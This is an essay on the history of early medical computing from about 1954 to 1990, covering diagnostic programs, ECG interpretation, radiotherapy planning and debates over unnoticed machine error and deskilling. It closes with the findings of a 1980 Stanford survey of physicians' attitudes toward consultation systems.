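# Unnoticed machine error and loss of clinical skill in early medical computing, weighed against the hope of fewer human mistakes

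## What early medical computers did, and what was hoped and feared of them

Medical computing began in the 1950s, when hospitals and medical schools used punched-card machines, and then electronic computers, for diagnosis, patient records and radiation doses. Its early period runs from about 1954 to 1990. In 1954 the British physician F. A. Nash described, in *Differential Diagnosis*, a cardboard device that helped a doctor think of the possible diseases. By the late 1980s confidence had declined. Schwartz and colleagues (1987) conceded in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* that few programs, if any, had an active role as consultants to physicians, although doctors had heard for decades that such help was coming.

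People hoped that computers would make up for the limits of doctors' memory. *Digital Futures Past* (Greene and Lea, 2019), a short history of the period, quotes the inventor Vladimir Zworykin, who warned in 1964 that medical information had become "far too large to be encompassed by the memory of any single man". A machine that forgot nothing might catch what a busy doctor missed. But people also feared that computers would introduce mistakes of their own and that doctors would come to depend on them.

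### Programs that suggested a diagnosis

Computer-aided diagnosis means using a program to turn a patient's symptoms, physical signs and test results into a ranked list of possible diseases for a doctor to consider. With the 1954 device, doctors did a simple version of this by hand. Each cardboard strip stood for a symptom or sign, and a doctor who lined up a patient's strips could see at a glance which diseases fitted. Nash called it "in no way a substitute for books, knowledge, experience, or clinical judgment", and added that, like any tool, it could be misused.

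A few years later physicians at Cornell and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, working with IBM engineers, replaced the strips with punched cards for diseases of the blood, and then moved the work to an IBM 704 computer. They gave the machine raw patient data and had it sort the symptoms and signs into clusters. The clusters largely matched the textbooks, which was reassuring in 1959. By 1969, according to Greene and Lea, the same team had concluded that the method could promise no more than that, even in a field suited to logical sorting. The doctor's part was small. *Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis Revisited*, a commentary on the period, points out that computers then worked only in batches, so the user submitted all the findings at once and collected the answer later, with no step-by-step exchange.

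Most of the programs that followed were statistical. For each disease, they used its incidence or prior probability (the share of a clinic's patients who have it, before anyone considers their findings) and the frequency of each finding among patients who have it. They combined these figures using Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, to calculate the probability of each disease in a patient. Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted argued for this approach in print in 1959, and a team in Leeds later applied it to acute abdominal pain. To keep the arithmetic manageable, many programs also made the independence assumption, which is that among patients with the same disease, the presence of one finding does not change the chance of another.

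*Computer-Aided Medical Diagnosis* (Rogers, Ryack and Moeller, 1979) surveyed 58 systems that researchers had tested. Sixty per cent used Bayes' rule, and most of the systems had never left the experimental stage. Thirty-five of the studies fell into three of the 17 standard classes of disease: digestive disorders, mental disorders, and the group that includes hormonal and nutritional disorders. Diagnostic accuracy, the share of cases in which the leading diagnosis matches the one finally established, ranged from 57 to 100 per cent among the Bayes programs alone. The lowest figure came from trying to distinguish between asthma, two kinds of bronchitis and emphysema, and one of the perfect scores came from work on gastric ulcers. When a researcher ran ten different formulas on a single set of data, the results differed by only 13 per cent. An accuracy figure from this period therefore reflects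 the choice of diseases at least as much as the merit of the program, so comparing figures across studies is mostly uninformative.

Expert systems, which arrived in the 1970s, reason from rules or disease profiles that their builders have written down from specialists' knowledge. MYCIN, built at Stanford, used such rules to recommend drugs for infections, and INTERNIST, built at Pittsburgh, attempted to cover all of internal medicine. For a patient with pain low on the right side of the abdomen, a statistical program calculates how likely appendicitis is from how often past patients with appendicitis, and with other conditions, had that pain. An expert system applies a rule like a surgeon's own, such as suspecting the appendix if the pain began in the middle and moved to the right. The distinction is not always clear, because some statistical programs used doctors' guesses at the frequencies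 instead of counted cases, but those programs still made an explicit calculation on frequencies rather than following a specialist's line of reasoning.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

An older dispute in psychology continued alongside this one. *Comparative efficiency of informal (subjective, impressionistic) and formal (mechanical, algorithmic) prediction procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines the two sides by how the data about a case are combined. In clinical prediction, a person thinks the case over informally, perhaps after discussing it with colleagues. In statistical (or "mechanical") prediction, a fixed procedure such as an equation combines the data, so the same data always yield the same answer.

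Under this definition, a prediction can be statistical whatever the source of its data, even if one of the numbers in the equation is a psychiatrist's vague impression of a patient. It also doesn't have to involve a computer. A nurse adding up a score on paper is making a statistical prediction, while a doctor who reads a computer-printed blood count and then decides for himself is making a clinical one. An expert system doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it applies a fixed procedure based on a clinician's experience. People who objected to "the computer" were sometimes objecting to the formula, and would have disliked it just as much if it had been printed on a card.

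### Tracings, records, reminders and doses

Automatic reading of the electrocardiogram (ECG), the recording of the heart's electrical activity, was so successful that, as Greene and Lea remark, people no longer think of it as computer diagnosis. *Automated ECG Interpretation* (Macfarlane and Kennedy, 2021) traces it to 1957 and Hubert Pipberger's laboratory at a veterans' hospital in Washington. His program gave every diagnosis a probability, and the probabilities had to add up to 1, so if a patient's next recording showed a second abnormality, the probability of the first fell even if that part of the heart was no better. In 1959 Cesar Caceres, also in Washington, instead programmed the criteria that cardiologists already used. At Glasgow Royal Infirmary, where a system went into routine use around 1971, one technician ran the tape recorder while another watched the signal on a screen and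 started converting it to digital form.

A European project later tested ECG programs on 1,220 patients whose condition was documented, and published its results in 1991. Which type of program made more errors depended on the standard used to judge them. Programs built on conventional criteria agreed better with a panel of eight cardiologists, while those built on probabilities agreed better with the clinical diagnosis, which rested on evidence other than the ECG.

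Attempts to computerize hospital records were less successful. A group at Tulane University had a complete patient record on magnetic tape by 1960, and in 1962 Massachusetts General Hospital began a project to connect terminals on its wards to a remote shared computer. The system broke down under the load of patient care and stayed off for hours at a time. In 1968 Octo Barnett, the physician who led the hospital's side of the project, called the fully automated hospital "as much a mirage today as it was ten years ago". Hospitals instead used computers for billing, admissions and laboratory work.

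In *Protocol-based computer reminders, the quality of care and the non-perfectability of man*, McDonald (1976) tested a simpler kind of program in an outpatient clinic. It checked patients' records against written protocols and prompted the doctor to order a test, look for a sign or change a treatment. Doctors acted on the events covered by the protocols more than twice as often with the prompts as without them, and whether they were in their first or third year of postgraduate training made no significant difference. McDonald concluded that many of the errors came from "man's limitations as a data processor" rather than from correctable faults.

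A wrong number could do the most direct harm in radiotherapy planning. Planners working by hand overlaid charts of the dose from each beam and added up the doses, which the British Institute of Radiology's *1950s radiotherapy physics* describes as long and laborious. In 1955 K. C. Tsien, at Memorial Hospital in New York, put the dose figures for the hospital's machines on punched cards and used a tabulating machine to add them. *The evolution of computerized treatment planning for brachytherapy* (Aronowitz and Rivard, 2014) reports that this let staff compare several plans in the time one had taken. Planning was cruder in brachytherapy, in which the doctor places radioactive sources inside the body. At Memorial, the doctor often worked out the dose while the patient's chest or abdomen was open, so he multiplied the average of the tumour's three dimensions by ten to find how much radon to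 implant. Larger tumours frequently got too little radiation, but nobody recognised this because staff did not at first calculate the dose after the implant.

Few hospitals had a computer that could do better. From 1967, Memorial ran the calculations for other institutions and returned the results by teletype. It served six institutions at first and more than sixty by 1972. According to *Treatment planning and the development of modern external beam radiotherapy*, an online exhibit by the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, computerised planning became widely available only in the 1970s.

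| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1954 | A cardboard aid to diagnosis appears in the *Lancet* |
| 1955 | Punched cards calculate radiotherapy doses in New York |
| 1957 | Work on automatic ECG reading begins in Washington |
| 1959 | Ledley and Lusted publish on reasoning in diagnosis; a blood-disease program runs on an IBM 704 |
| 1962 | Massachusetts General Hospital starts its computer project |
| about 1971 | Glasgow Royal Infirmary introduces routine computer reading of ECGs |
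| 1972 | The Leeds team reports on its abdominal pain program |
| mid-1970s | MYCIN and other expert systems take shape |
| 1976 | A trial of computer reminders appears in the *New England Journal of Medicine* |
| early 1980s | The Glasgow ECG program goes on sale |
| late 1980s | Radiotherapy planning programs for personal computers reach the market |

### Four claims in one argument

Greene and Lea found that some physicians in the 1960s welcomed the computer's mindless regularity as a cure for errors that came from being "too human", while others expected bugs in the code, or the biases of its programmers, to add new errors. In 1967 a magazine for doctors described an "idiot machine" that could produce mistakes as fast as correct answers. Such disputes usually mixed four claims: that machines will reduce human mistakes, that machines will make errors nobody notices, that nobody will feel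 responsible for those errors, and that formulas will displace experience and skill. Any of these can be true while the others are false. For example, a dose program might prevent a hundred arithmetic errors a year and also contain a fault that no one notices, so evidence that it prevents errors would not rule out such a fault.

Testing whether machines reduce mistakes requires counting the mistakes that reach patients, with and without the machine, among similar patients. On a surgical ward, these might include ruptured appendices and negative laparotomies, which are abdominal operations that find nothing needing surgery. A fall in both would support the hope of fewer mistakes. It would count against that hope if one fell while the other rose, or if the total stayed level once the machine's own errors were included. High diagnostic accuracy on old case notes is much weaker evidence, since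 a program can score well without changing what any doctor does.

Unrecognised machine error is a wrong output, caused by faulty code, data or use, that the people relying on it do not detect. It is hard to study because undetected errors go unreported, so a clean record proves little, and accident inquiries cover only errors that were eventually discovered. A better test is to plant known errors in the output and see whether users find them. If users miss planted errors in cases they would have got right alone, that is evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of a warning, in place of one's own checking. If they catch the machine's errors as readily as a colleague's, the fear looks exaggerated. The comparison with people matters because unnoticed error existed before the computer, as the underdosed tumours show. It also matters in a case that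 Greene and Lea take from the medical library. A study of MEDLARS, the first large computerised index of medical articles, found that its searches retrieved 58 per cent of the relevant papers. A doctor could not have told from the list what was missing, but a human indexer did about as well.

Everybody may know about an error without anyone feeling responsible for it, because the doctor blames the programmer, the programmer blames the data and the hospital blames the doctor. Researchers can survey doctors about whom they would hold to account, and can test in experiments whether people check less carefully once a machine shares the task. Court decisions and contracts settle who is liable, not who feels responsible. A named person who has the duty and the means to check the output, and does check it, would be evidence against the claim that nobody feels responsible. Much of this is now called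 assurance, meaning the testing, documentation, oversight and monitoring that are supposed to justify confidence in a medical system before and during its use.

The last claim, about experience and skill, has caused the most confusion. Deskilling is a practitioner's loss of a skill because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice. Showing it requires testing the same practitioners without the machine, both before it was introduced and after they have used it for some time, ideally alongside colleagues who never had it. A decline only among the users would support the claim, while steady or improved performance would be evidence against it.

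A trainee who never learned to read an ECG because the printout always came with an interpretation has not lost a skill, so a before-and-after test would show no drop. Detecting the effect would require comparing trainees who learned with the machine and trainees who learned without it. Rogers and colleagues wrote their review with an extreme case in mind, the US Navy hospital corpsman who was the only medically trained person aboard a submarine and whose young, healthy crewmates gave him hardly any practice with serious disease. A diagnostic program was meant to stand in for experience he could not get, so it would not have deskilled him, although it might also have removed a reason to send someone better trained.

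A physician could also lose status or work while keeping all his skill, if a formula took precedence over his judgment or the hospital hired fewer physicians. The evidence for such losses lies in staffing, pay and the rules about who decides. These worries were a large part of the debate. The University of Oxford's notice of *Digitizing Diagnosis*, a history by Andrew Lea, includes the authority and identity of physicians among the concerns that drove the debate. A doctor who said in 1965 that the computer would ruin clinical judgment may have meant that his own skill would decline, that his students would never become skilled, or that people would stop consulting him.

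## The arguments doctors and engineers made in print

The best-known early case for computers in diagnosis is *Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis*, published in *Science* in 1959 by Robert Ledley, who had trained in dentistry and physics, and Lee Lusted, a radiologist. The later commentary *Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis Revisited* ranks it above every other article on the subject from before 1960. Ledley and Lusted set out the main hope of the period and admitted several of the dangers that critics later held against it.

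### Errors of memory and errors of reasoning

A doctor making a diagnosis collects the facts, lists the diseases that might explain them, and strikes diseases off the list until one or a few are left. Ledley and Lusted held that many diagnostic errors are omissions. If the right disease never gets onto the list, careful thought about the others will not find it. A machine could hold a longer list than anyone can remember and remind the doctor of what he had overlooked. They also made the bolder claim that errors of reasoning "can be eliminated" if explicit rules of logic govern the steps from findings to diagnosis.

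Suppose, as an invented example, that there are only two diseases, A and B, and two signs, fever and rash. Each of the four can be present or absent, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible combinations. Suppose also that the textbooks state that everyone with B has a fever, that A on its own always causes a rash, that B on its own never does, and that neither sign occurs without at least one of the diseases. Only six of the 16 combinations are consistent with all four statements. A patient with a rash and no fever must have A alone. A patient with both signs certainly has A and may also have B, so the doctor needs another test. A hurried doctor might stop at A because it explains both signs, but a machine that checks every combination will also list A and B together as a possible diagnosis.

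But logic guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the textbook's statements. If elderly patients sometimes have B without a fever, the first statement is false, and the machine will rule out B in every elderly patient with a rash and no fever, even though its reasoning is valid. So a machine can eliminate errors of reasoning in this narrow sense and still give wrong diagnoses. Medicine also has few statements with "always" or "never" in them, so Ledley and Lusted used probability to rank the diseases that logic could not exclude, and value theory, the mathematics of weighing good outcomes against bad ones, to choose a treatment.

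The claim about reminders is easier to defend, because it requires only that the doctor can judge a disease properly once he has thought of it. McDonald's 1976 trial of reminders fits this claim, although ordering a forgotten test is easier than recognising a rare disease. Longer lists also take longer to work through. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, a simple program could draw lists of diseases from INTERNIST's store of profiles, but these were usually too long to narrow the diagnosis much. They worked as a checklist, which is roughly what Ledley and Lusted had asked for.

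### More than one person could know

Vladimir Zworykin, an engineer, turned to medicine after retiring from research at the electronics company RCA. According to Hagley, a museum and library in Delaware, he set up a group of engineers, statisticians and physicians to write diagnostic programs because health care costs were rising and medical staff were in short supply.

He also argued in 1964 that the usual remedies of abstracts, summaries and indexes could not give doctors the knowledge they needed in a form they could use in practice. Since a computer could search a very large store very quickly, he thought it reasonable to treat electronic memory as an extension of the physician's own. The argument lasted for decades, and *Will Computers Dehumanize Medical Care* (1984), an article for family doctors, supported it with a figure from studies at the University of Pittsburgh. They had found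 that responding properly to a patient whose problem nobody has yet classified can require at least 300,000 separate pieces of information.

The size of the literature shows that doctors need help, but a machine can help only if someone gives it the right information, and Zworykin knew that no one had yet done so. Zworykin (1963), in *A mechanized matching procedure for computer aided differential diagnosis*, described equipment that compared a photographic record of a patient's symptoms with standard films for the known diseases. It needed a standard list of weighted symptoms for each disease, and he was designing it in anticipation of such lists. Greene and Lea recount that when his team searched the medical literature for the data, they found that researchers and clinicians reported cases according to their own preferences and biases. This made it hard to build the machine that doctors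 wanted because the literature was so disordered.

Other enthusiasts made stronger claims. Keeve Brodman, a psychiatrist at Cornell whose team tested a diagnostic system on nearly 6,000 outpatients, believed by 1959 that interpreting symptoms correctly could be entirely logical, and defined completely enough for a machine to do it. His colleagues working on blood diseases expected the computer to go further and revise its own tables of disease as new cases came in, perhaps more accurately than physicians could, and they saw this feedback as a strength.

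### The dangers Ledley and Lusted admitted

Ledley and Lusted imagined a deck of cards, one for each past patient, recording the findings and the diagnosis. A doctor counts the cards to estimate how often a disease produces a sign. Each new patient adds a card, so the estimates should improve with experience. But Ledley and Lusted saw that if some of the old diagnoses are wrong, the errors stay in the deck and carry over into the estimates used for later patients.

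Suppose a clinic sees 100 patients with disease B, of whom 30 have no fever, and its doctors mistake those 30 for cases of disease A. The deck will then hold 70 cards for B, all with fever, and a count will show that B always causes fever. When another patient arrives with B and no fever, the machine will suggest A. The doctor will probably agree, since he would have made the same diagnosis, and the clinic will file a 31st wrong card. Their agreement will look like confirmation even though both diagnoses come from the same mistake. Collecting more cases doesn't help if doctors diagnose them in the same way. To correct the error, the clinic needs independent evidence, such as an operation, a post-mortem or the later course of the illness.

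The other danger was that the statistics would go out of date, because epidemics change how common a disease is and new treatments change how it looks. A clinic has to save cards for years to get reliable frequencies for a rare disease, but it has to discard old cards to keep those frequencies current. It may not be possible to do both, and rare diseases are the ones a doctor is most likely to forget. The doctor could not tell from the machine's output that its figures were out of date.

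Ledley and Lusted also told doctors who feared displacement that they would need to learn the methods of logic and probability behind the machine's advice, on top of all their present medical knowledge. Doctors who learned these methods would be better able to notice a bad figure or a doubtful assumption. But Ledley and Lusted were describing what doctors ought to do, and a busy doctor could use the output without learning anything about its source. Their answer also left open whether he would keep practising the skill of making his own list once a machine supplied one.

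### The "idiot machine"

The trade press put the case against computers more bluntly. In its 1967 passage on the "idiot machine", which Greene and Lea quote, *Medical World News* argued that diagnosis requires judgment and that a computer has none, so its programmers must supply it. The magazine also made a separate point about how quickly a computer could turn out errors.

A defender could fairly say of the first point that a textbook also gives the reader somebody else's judgment, and nobody calls a textbook an idiot. But a reader can see a textbook's statement about fever and disagree with it, while a program may apply the same statement without displaying it. As for speed, a doctor with a mistaken belief affects his own patients, and a colleague may correct him. A program with the same mistake repeats it in every hospital that installs it. However, a repeated error leaves a pattern that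 an investigator can find, and one correction then fixes it everywhere, whereas a thousand doctors who are each wrong in their own way are much harder to correct. The magazine was right that errors could multiply, but whether they would go unnoticed depended on whether anyone looked for the pattern.

Greene and Lea cite a 1969 article in *Hospital Physician*, *Push-button medicine is no pipe dream!*, for the warnings about bugs and programmers' biases. The two kinds of error have to be found in different ways. Testing a program against its author's specification can reveal a bug, because a bug makes the program do something its author did not intend. A biased program may do exactly what its author intended and so pass that test, and the bias would show only when the program's results were compared with what was really wrong with the patients.

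That comparison was difficult because specialists often disagreed about the correct diagnosis, and developers struggled to define a standard for judging their programs. If the standard was the opinion of the specialists who had supplied the program's rules, a mistaken belief they all held would count as correct.

### Reasoning no doctor could follow

Engineers disagreed about whether a diagnostic program should reason like a doctor. Robert Taylor of IBM saw no reason why it should, and said that nobody builds a car with legs. According to Greene and Lea, many people were deeply unsettled by the prospect of a diagnosis that no human mind could follow.

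The two sides disagree about what a doctor needs in order to trust advice. In support of Taylor's view, doctors rely every day on laboratory tests whose chemistry they couldn't explain, because the tests have a good record. But a test gives one measurement, which the doctor then weighs against everything else he knows, whereas a program's diagnosis is supposed to include that weighing already. If the patient recently took a drug that hides fever, the doctor needs to know whether the program allowed for it, and he can't learn that from a good average record on other patients.

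By 1987 some leading developers disagreed with Taylor. In *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, William Schwartz of Tufts University and two computer scientists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote that it was "obviously unreasonable" for a physician to rely on a program without an explanation. Because the physician was responsible for the patient, they argued, a program had to justify its conclusions to him as any consultant would. They reported that programs which compared a patient's findings with stored profiles of diseases could not do this. They had more hope for newer programs that reasoned about how one bodily abnormality causes another, because software could turn that reasoning into ordinary English.

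They also described systems whose behaviour was hard to predict, even for the people who wrote them. In a program made of if-then rules, one rule can alter the effect of another, even though each looks independent. The programmer has to anticipate how every rule will interact with every other. A program with 100 rules has 4,950 pairs to consider, and one with 500 has 124,750, not counting combinations of three. Adding new knowledge to such a program often interfered with what it already contained, in unexpected ways that were hard to repair. Rule-based programs had done well at tracing faults on telephone lines, but a telephone company can tolerate a missed defect more easily than a doctor can a missed diagnosis in a very sick patient.

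An explanation can show the doctor that the program ignored the drug, but a false rule can sound as plausible in plain English as a true one.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had drawn a more general conclusion about such systems in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He argued that large programs grow through additions and repairs by many programmers over many years, until no individual understands the whole. People keep relying on them, and when something goes wrong, nobody feels that the decision was theirs. Of all the critics, Weizenbaum came closest to joining two of the fears, that errors would go unnoticed and that nobody would answer for them. His argument applies with less force to a small, well-documented program that one named person understands and maintains, which suggests a possible remedy.

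### Formulas against clinical judgment

Alvan Feinstein, a physician at Yale, objected more to the mathematics than to the machine. In *An Analysis of Diagnostic Reasoning* (1974), he argued that a doctor makes a series of intermediate decisions between the findings and the diagnosis, each identifying and, if possible, explaining what the previous stage found. A doctor with a breathless patient might first attribute the breathlessness to fluid on the lungs, then the fluid to a failing heart, and then the failing heart to a damaged valve. Bayesian and other statistical theories skipped these steps and went straight from the findings to the name of a disease. Feinstein thought this left a purely statistical approach with "insurmountable handicaps".

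Feinstein's article was about constructing clinical algorithms, which are explicit step-by-step procedures, so he accepted that doctors could write their reasoning down. He objected that the statisticians had written down the wrong thing. A Bayesian could answer that a formula doesn't have to copy the doctor's reasoning if it arrives at the right disease, much as Taylor's car doesn't need legs. Feinstein's point is stronger where the reasoning itself matters, for example when the treatment depends on why the heart is failing and the program's diagnosis is only "heart failure".

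Feinstein was angrier by the time he wrote *The haze of Bayes, the aerial palaces of decision analysis* (1977), whose full title ends with a "computerized Ouija board". He blamed past "clinical disasters" on the worship of mathematics in testing treatments, and complained that clinicians had now become infatuated with mathematical models for other decisions too. These models had moved from mathematical publications into journals that were supposed to deal with clinical reality. He told clinicians to study them, at the least for "intellectual self-defense". Like Ledley and Lusted, he wanted doctors to learn the mathematics, but his aim was to help them resist it.

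The philosopher Patrick Suppes was more sympathetic to the doctors' objections than most advocates of Bayes' rule were. In *The Logic of Clinical Judgment*, Suppes (1979) found two good intellectual reasons for their resistance. First, an experienced doctor's judgment may draw on more than he can put into rules, just as people easily recognise faces and familiar smells but can describe the evidence only poorly and vaguely. Second, even when the data are explicit, as laboratory results are, doctors often have no rule for calculating how likely a whole set of results is for a given disease, particularly if they suspect that the results depend strongly on one another.

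The second objection is more serious because dependence between findings complicates the calculation itself, whether a doctor or a computer performs it. Doctors can't state their rules, as the first objection holds, but a formula built from counted cases doesn't require them to. Computers have since learned to recognise faces from examples, without anyone writing down a description of a face.

Suppes respected both objections but still wanted researchers to use Bayes' rule as far as they could. He noted that a program for congenital heart disease had been nearly as accurate as experienced cardiologists. But he saw no reason to believe that any simple mechanical use of the rule would ever produce satisfactory automatic diagnoses of individual patients. He thought the diagnosis of infectious diseases might become nearly automatic, but he could foresee nothing like that for psychiatry.

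Suppes also pointed out that arguments about diagnosis tended to overlook the choice of treatment. A man with serious heart disease has to choose between surgery, drugs and no treatment, and a full calculation would need the chance of each outcome and the value he places on it. Suppes doubted that doctors could supply all the numbers or that most patients could use them. He suggested studying large groups of patients instead, to find how often each treatment led to recovery, death or serious side effects, and what it cost. Doctors could use the results as a guide without handing individual decisions to a formula. Research of this kind had already shown that nonspecialists tended to prescribe more antibiotics than their patients needed. Doctors can use such statistics to check their habits while still making the diagnosis themselves, which avoids most of what Feinstein disliked.

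The developers writing in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* judged that, by the late 1980s, flow charts, formal logic and decision analysis had shown little or no practical value outside extremely narrow fields. These included methods each side had favoured, the logic of Ledley and Lusted and step-by-step charts of the general kind Feinstein preferred. The developers still thought some of the discarded methods might be useful as parts of a larger program.

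### Whether the computer would replace the doctor

In 1960 Zworykin complained of the "misconception" that his group wanted to replace the doctor with a "cold, hard, calculating machine". Advocates said the computer would relieve the shortage of physicians by doing their monotonous work, which would give them more time with patients. Critics feared it would damage the personal bond between doctor and patient. Greene and Lea observe that anyone who wanted to automate diagnosis had to decide which parts of a doctor's work were routine and which were inescapably human. Doctors who took pride in their diagnoses were unlikely to welcome an engineer's claim that diagnosis was routine.

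In *Medicine and the Computer*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the physician William Schwartz (1970) predicted that computing would have its main effect by adding to the physician's intellectual functions and, in some cases, "largely replacing" them. He favoured this because he thought it would affect both the supply of doctors and the quality of care. But he warned of psychological, organisational, legal, economic and technical problems, which he called social costs, and he thought the technology would be neither effective nor acceptable unless people considered them beforehand. Because a leading advocate predicted partial replacement, it is hard to dismiss the fear of replacement as a misunderstanding by doctors who had not read the literature.

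He expected the change by 2000. When he and his colleagues revisited the forecast in 1987, they still thought that programs that could greatly assist the physician might be available by 2000, but hardly any earlier.

Weizenbaum objected to replacement on different grounds. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by rephrasing what people typed as questions. He was disturbed to see people confide in it, and more disturbed when some psychiatrists proposed automated therapy that could treat several hundred patients an hour. He argued that computers ought not to do some tasks even if they can, because those tasks call for an understanding that comes only from living a human life. Evidence of accuracy can't refute this, since Weizenbaum accepted that the machine might perform well. An opponent has to argue about the value of human care, or about whether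 a patient who would otherwise get no therapy is better off with the program. The argument is also much stronger for psychotherapy than for adding up doses of radiation, which doesn't call for compassion.

### Whether an aid's mistakes would be noticed

Defenders of the computer usually replied that it only aids the doctor, who still makes the decision. Nash had said much the same about his cardboard strips. The reply is a reasonable answer to the fear of replacement, but it describes the builders' intentions, which could not stop a hospital from employing fewer doctors.

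Defending the machine as an aid does not answer the fear of unrecognised error unless the doctor will notice when the aid is wrong, and Zworykin's argument makes this doubtful. If a doctor needs the machine because no one can remember all the relevant information, he can't use his memory to check whether the machine has left something out. He also becomes less able to check the aid as his need for it grows. A specialist using a program in his own field might well recognise an odd result, but a Navy corpsman alone on a submarine, who needed the program far more, probably would not.

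Omissions are the machine errors that a doctor is least likely to notice. If a program wrongly suggests a rare disease, the doctor can look it up, examine the patient again or order a test, but if it wrongly leaves the disease out, he has nothing to look up. Ledley and Lusted had identified omissions as a main source of human error.

Greene and Lea found the same worry in the evaluation of the MEDLARS index. Its evaluator, F. W. Lancaster, asked how people could judge the computer's work when they had turned to it because there was too much material for them to process. Greene and Lea connect this with the death in 2001 of Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer in a trial of inhaled hexamethonium, a drug whose harmful effects had been widely reported in the 1950s. MEDLARS had begun with articles from 1963, and PubMed, the online index that grew out of it, originally went back no further, yet researchers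 often treated PubMed as if it held all medical knowledge. Greene and Lea write that Roche's death might have been prevented if the investigators had found the earlier reports. The index was working as designed and nobody had given it authority over the trial, so it was an aid in the defenders' sense. The case shows that leaving the decision to a human being is not enough if that person doesn't know what the aid has omitted, although one case can't show how often this happens, and the investigators could have searched older sources by hand.

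Programs that criticise a physician's plan deal with the problem better than programs that produce one. The developers writing in 1987 pointed out that criticising a plan is also far easier for a program. If the physician has to commit himself to a plan first, his opinion is at least independent of the machine's, and he keeps practising the skill. But he may take the absence of criticism as approval.

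Greene and Lea think today's questions about programs whose reasoning people can't follow, and about programs that copy human mistakes, continue an old debate that better technology is unlikely to end. Their examples support this for the arguments themselves. The examples also show that doctors and engineers did not form two opposing camps, since some of the most sobering assessments came from the engineers who had built the systems. But people who publish articles about computers are not typical of their profession, so these articles don't show how many ordinary doctors shared the same hopes and fears. Researchers began to study that with questionnaires.

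## What surveys found doctors feared

*An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) reviewed the earliest surveys, which gave conflicting answers. Mayne and colleagues reported in 1968 that physicians had little interest or faith in computing, but three other groups, between 1967 and 1972, found physicians supportive. One of the supportive studies was Startsman and Robinson's *The attitudes of medical and paramedical personnel toward computers* (1972). Melhorn and colleagues followed it up in 1979 and got almost identical results, though they warned that physicians might be reluctant to accept computers in clinical work.

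Most of these researchers had asked about computing in general, so a doctor who wanted a machine to print his bills could count as a supporter along with one who wanted it to suggest diagnoses. Randy Teach and Edward Shortliffe, at Stanford, borrowed the format of Startsman and Robinson's questionnaire but asked mainly about consultation systems, which advise a doctor on a particular patient. Shortliffe had built one, the expert system MYCIN, and wanted to know what would make doctors use such programs.

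### The Stanford survey

In August 1980 Stanford held a tutorial on medical computing, taught by 15 physicians and computer scientists who were developing consultation systems. About a month beforehand, Teach and Shortliffe sent their questionnaire to everyone who had registered. Eighty-five physicians filled it in, 90 per cent of those registered. For comparison, the researchers also wrote to a random sample of 149 doctors from Stanford's clinical faculty and affiliated practices nearby, who could either answer the questions or sign up for the tutorial. None signed up, and 61 (41 per cent) returned the questionnaire. Of the 146 physicians in the two groups, 46 per cent had no experience with computers.

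The first part of the questionnaire described eight uses of computers, some real and some imagined, from keeping medical records to standing in for physicians where there were too few. On average the doctors accepted 5.5 of the eight. Surgeons accepted 4.4, and doctors in fields such as internal medicine and paediatrics accepted 6.0. The doctors gave more support to uses presented as aids to them than to uses that automated work they traditionally did themselves, a distinction that defenders of the computer also drew in print.

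The second part listed 17 effects that consultation systems might have on medicine, nearly all of them harmful, and the doctors marked how much they agreed with each. Teach and Shortliffe turned the answers into scores from −2 to +2. A negative average means the doctors thought the effect likely, a positive one means they thought it unlikely, and 0 corresponds to "not sure". The table gives the scores for the effects most relevant to the published arguments.

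| Rank among 17 (most expected first) | Possible effect of consultation systems | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More government control of physicians' practices | −0.26 |
| 2 | Patients blame the program for errors in management | −0.23 |
| 3 | Higher cost of care | −0.14 |
| 4 | Threat to personal and professional privacy | +0.02 |
| 5 (tie) | Serious legal and ethical problems, such as malpractice | +0.32 |
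| 5 (tie) | Threat to the physician's self-image | +0.32 |
| 8 | "Cookbook medicine" and diminished judgment | +0.43 |
| 9 | Patients think less of the physician | +0.45 |
| 10 | Unreliability because of computer malfunctions | +0.51 |
| 11 (tie) | Dehumanised medical practice | +0.53 |
| 11 (tie) | Dependence on knowledge that is hard to keep up to date | +0.53 |
| 16 | Less need for specialists | +0.99 |

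The doctors expected only the first three. Fear of error ranked low, but the wording of the question limits what this shows. "Malfunction" suggests a breakdown, which a doctor would often notice, rather than an unrecognised machine error. The statement about outdated knowledge is closer to the danger that Ledley and Lusted described, and the doctors thought it about as unlikely as malfunctions. The questionnaire had no statement about whether a doctor would notice a wrong answer.

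The expectation that patients would blame the program is related to the fear that nobody would answer for mistakes, because a doctor who accepted the program's advice might then escape the complaint. The researchers asked only how likely patients were to blame the program, so the score doesn't show whether the doctors dreaded this or were relieved by it.

Teach and Shortliffe concluded that their results did not support Schwartz's 1970 idea that physicians were wary of these programs because they feared for their jobs and standing. The answers about jobs support their conclusion, since the doctors firmly rejected the suggestion that there would be less need for specialists. The evidence on standing is weaker, because the score of 0.32 for the threat to the physician's self-image is closer to "not sure" than to "somewhat disagree".

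Doctors were divided over whether computers would lead to a loss of judgment. Answers to the statement about cookbook medicine had a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 1.34, one of the largest on the list. For answers to vary that much on so short a scale, at least one doctor in eight must have expected this harm, and the real share was probably higher. Doctors were just as divided over Weizenbaum's fear that computers would dehumanise medicine. The average doctor did not share these two fears, but a sizeable minority agreed with the critics who published them.

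### A program that explains itself

In the last part, the doctors rated the importance of 15 abilities for a consultation system, with a positive score meaning that they thought the ability important. They put explaining its advice to the physician first, at 1.42, ahead of being available at any time and place, at 1.14. They did not insist on perfection, scoring "Should never make an incorrect diagnosis" at −0.45 and never making an error in treatment planning at −0.25. The lowest score, −0.80, went to becoming the standard for acceptable medical practice.

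These ratings make sense together if the doctors meant to catch the program's mistakes themselves. A doctor who expects some wrong answers needs to see the reasons for each one, and he won't want anyone to judge his work by the program's. The ratings also fit the position Schwartz and his colleagues took in 1987, against Taylor's view that a program needn't reason like a doctor. The doctors gave 0.64 to the demand that a program simulate physicians' thought processes, though they were rating explanation only as an idea.

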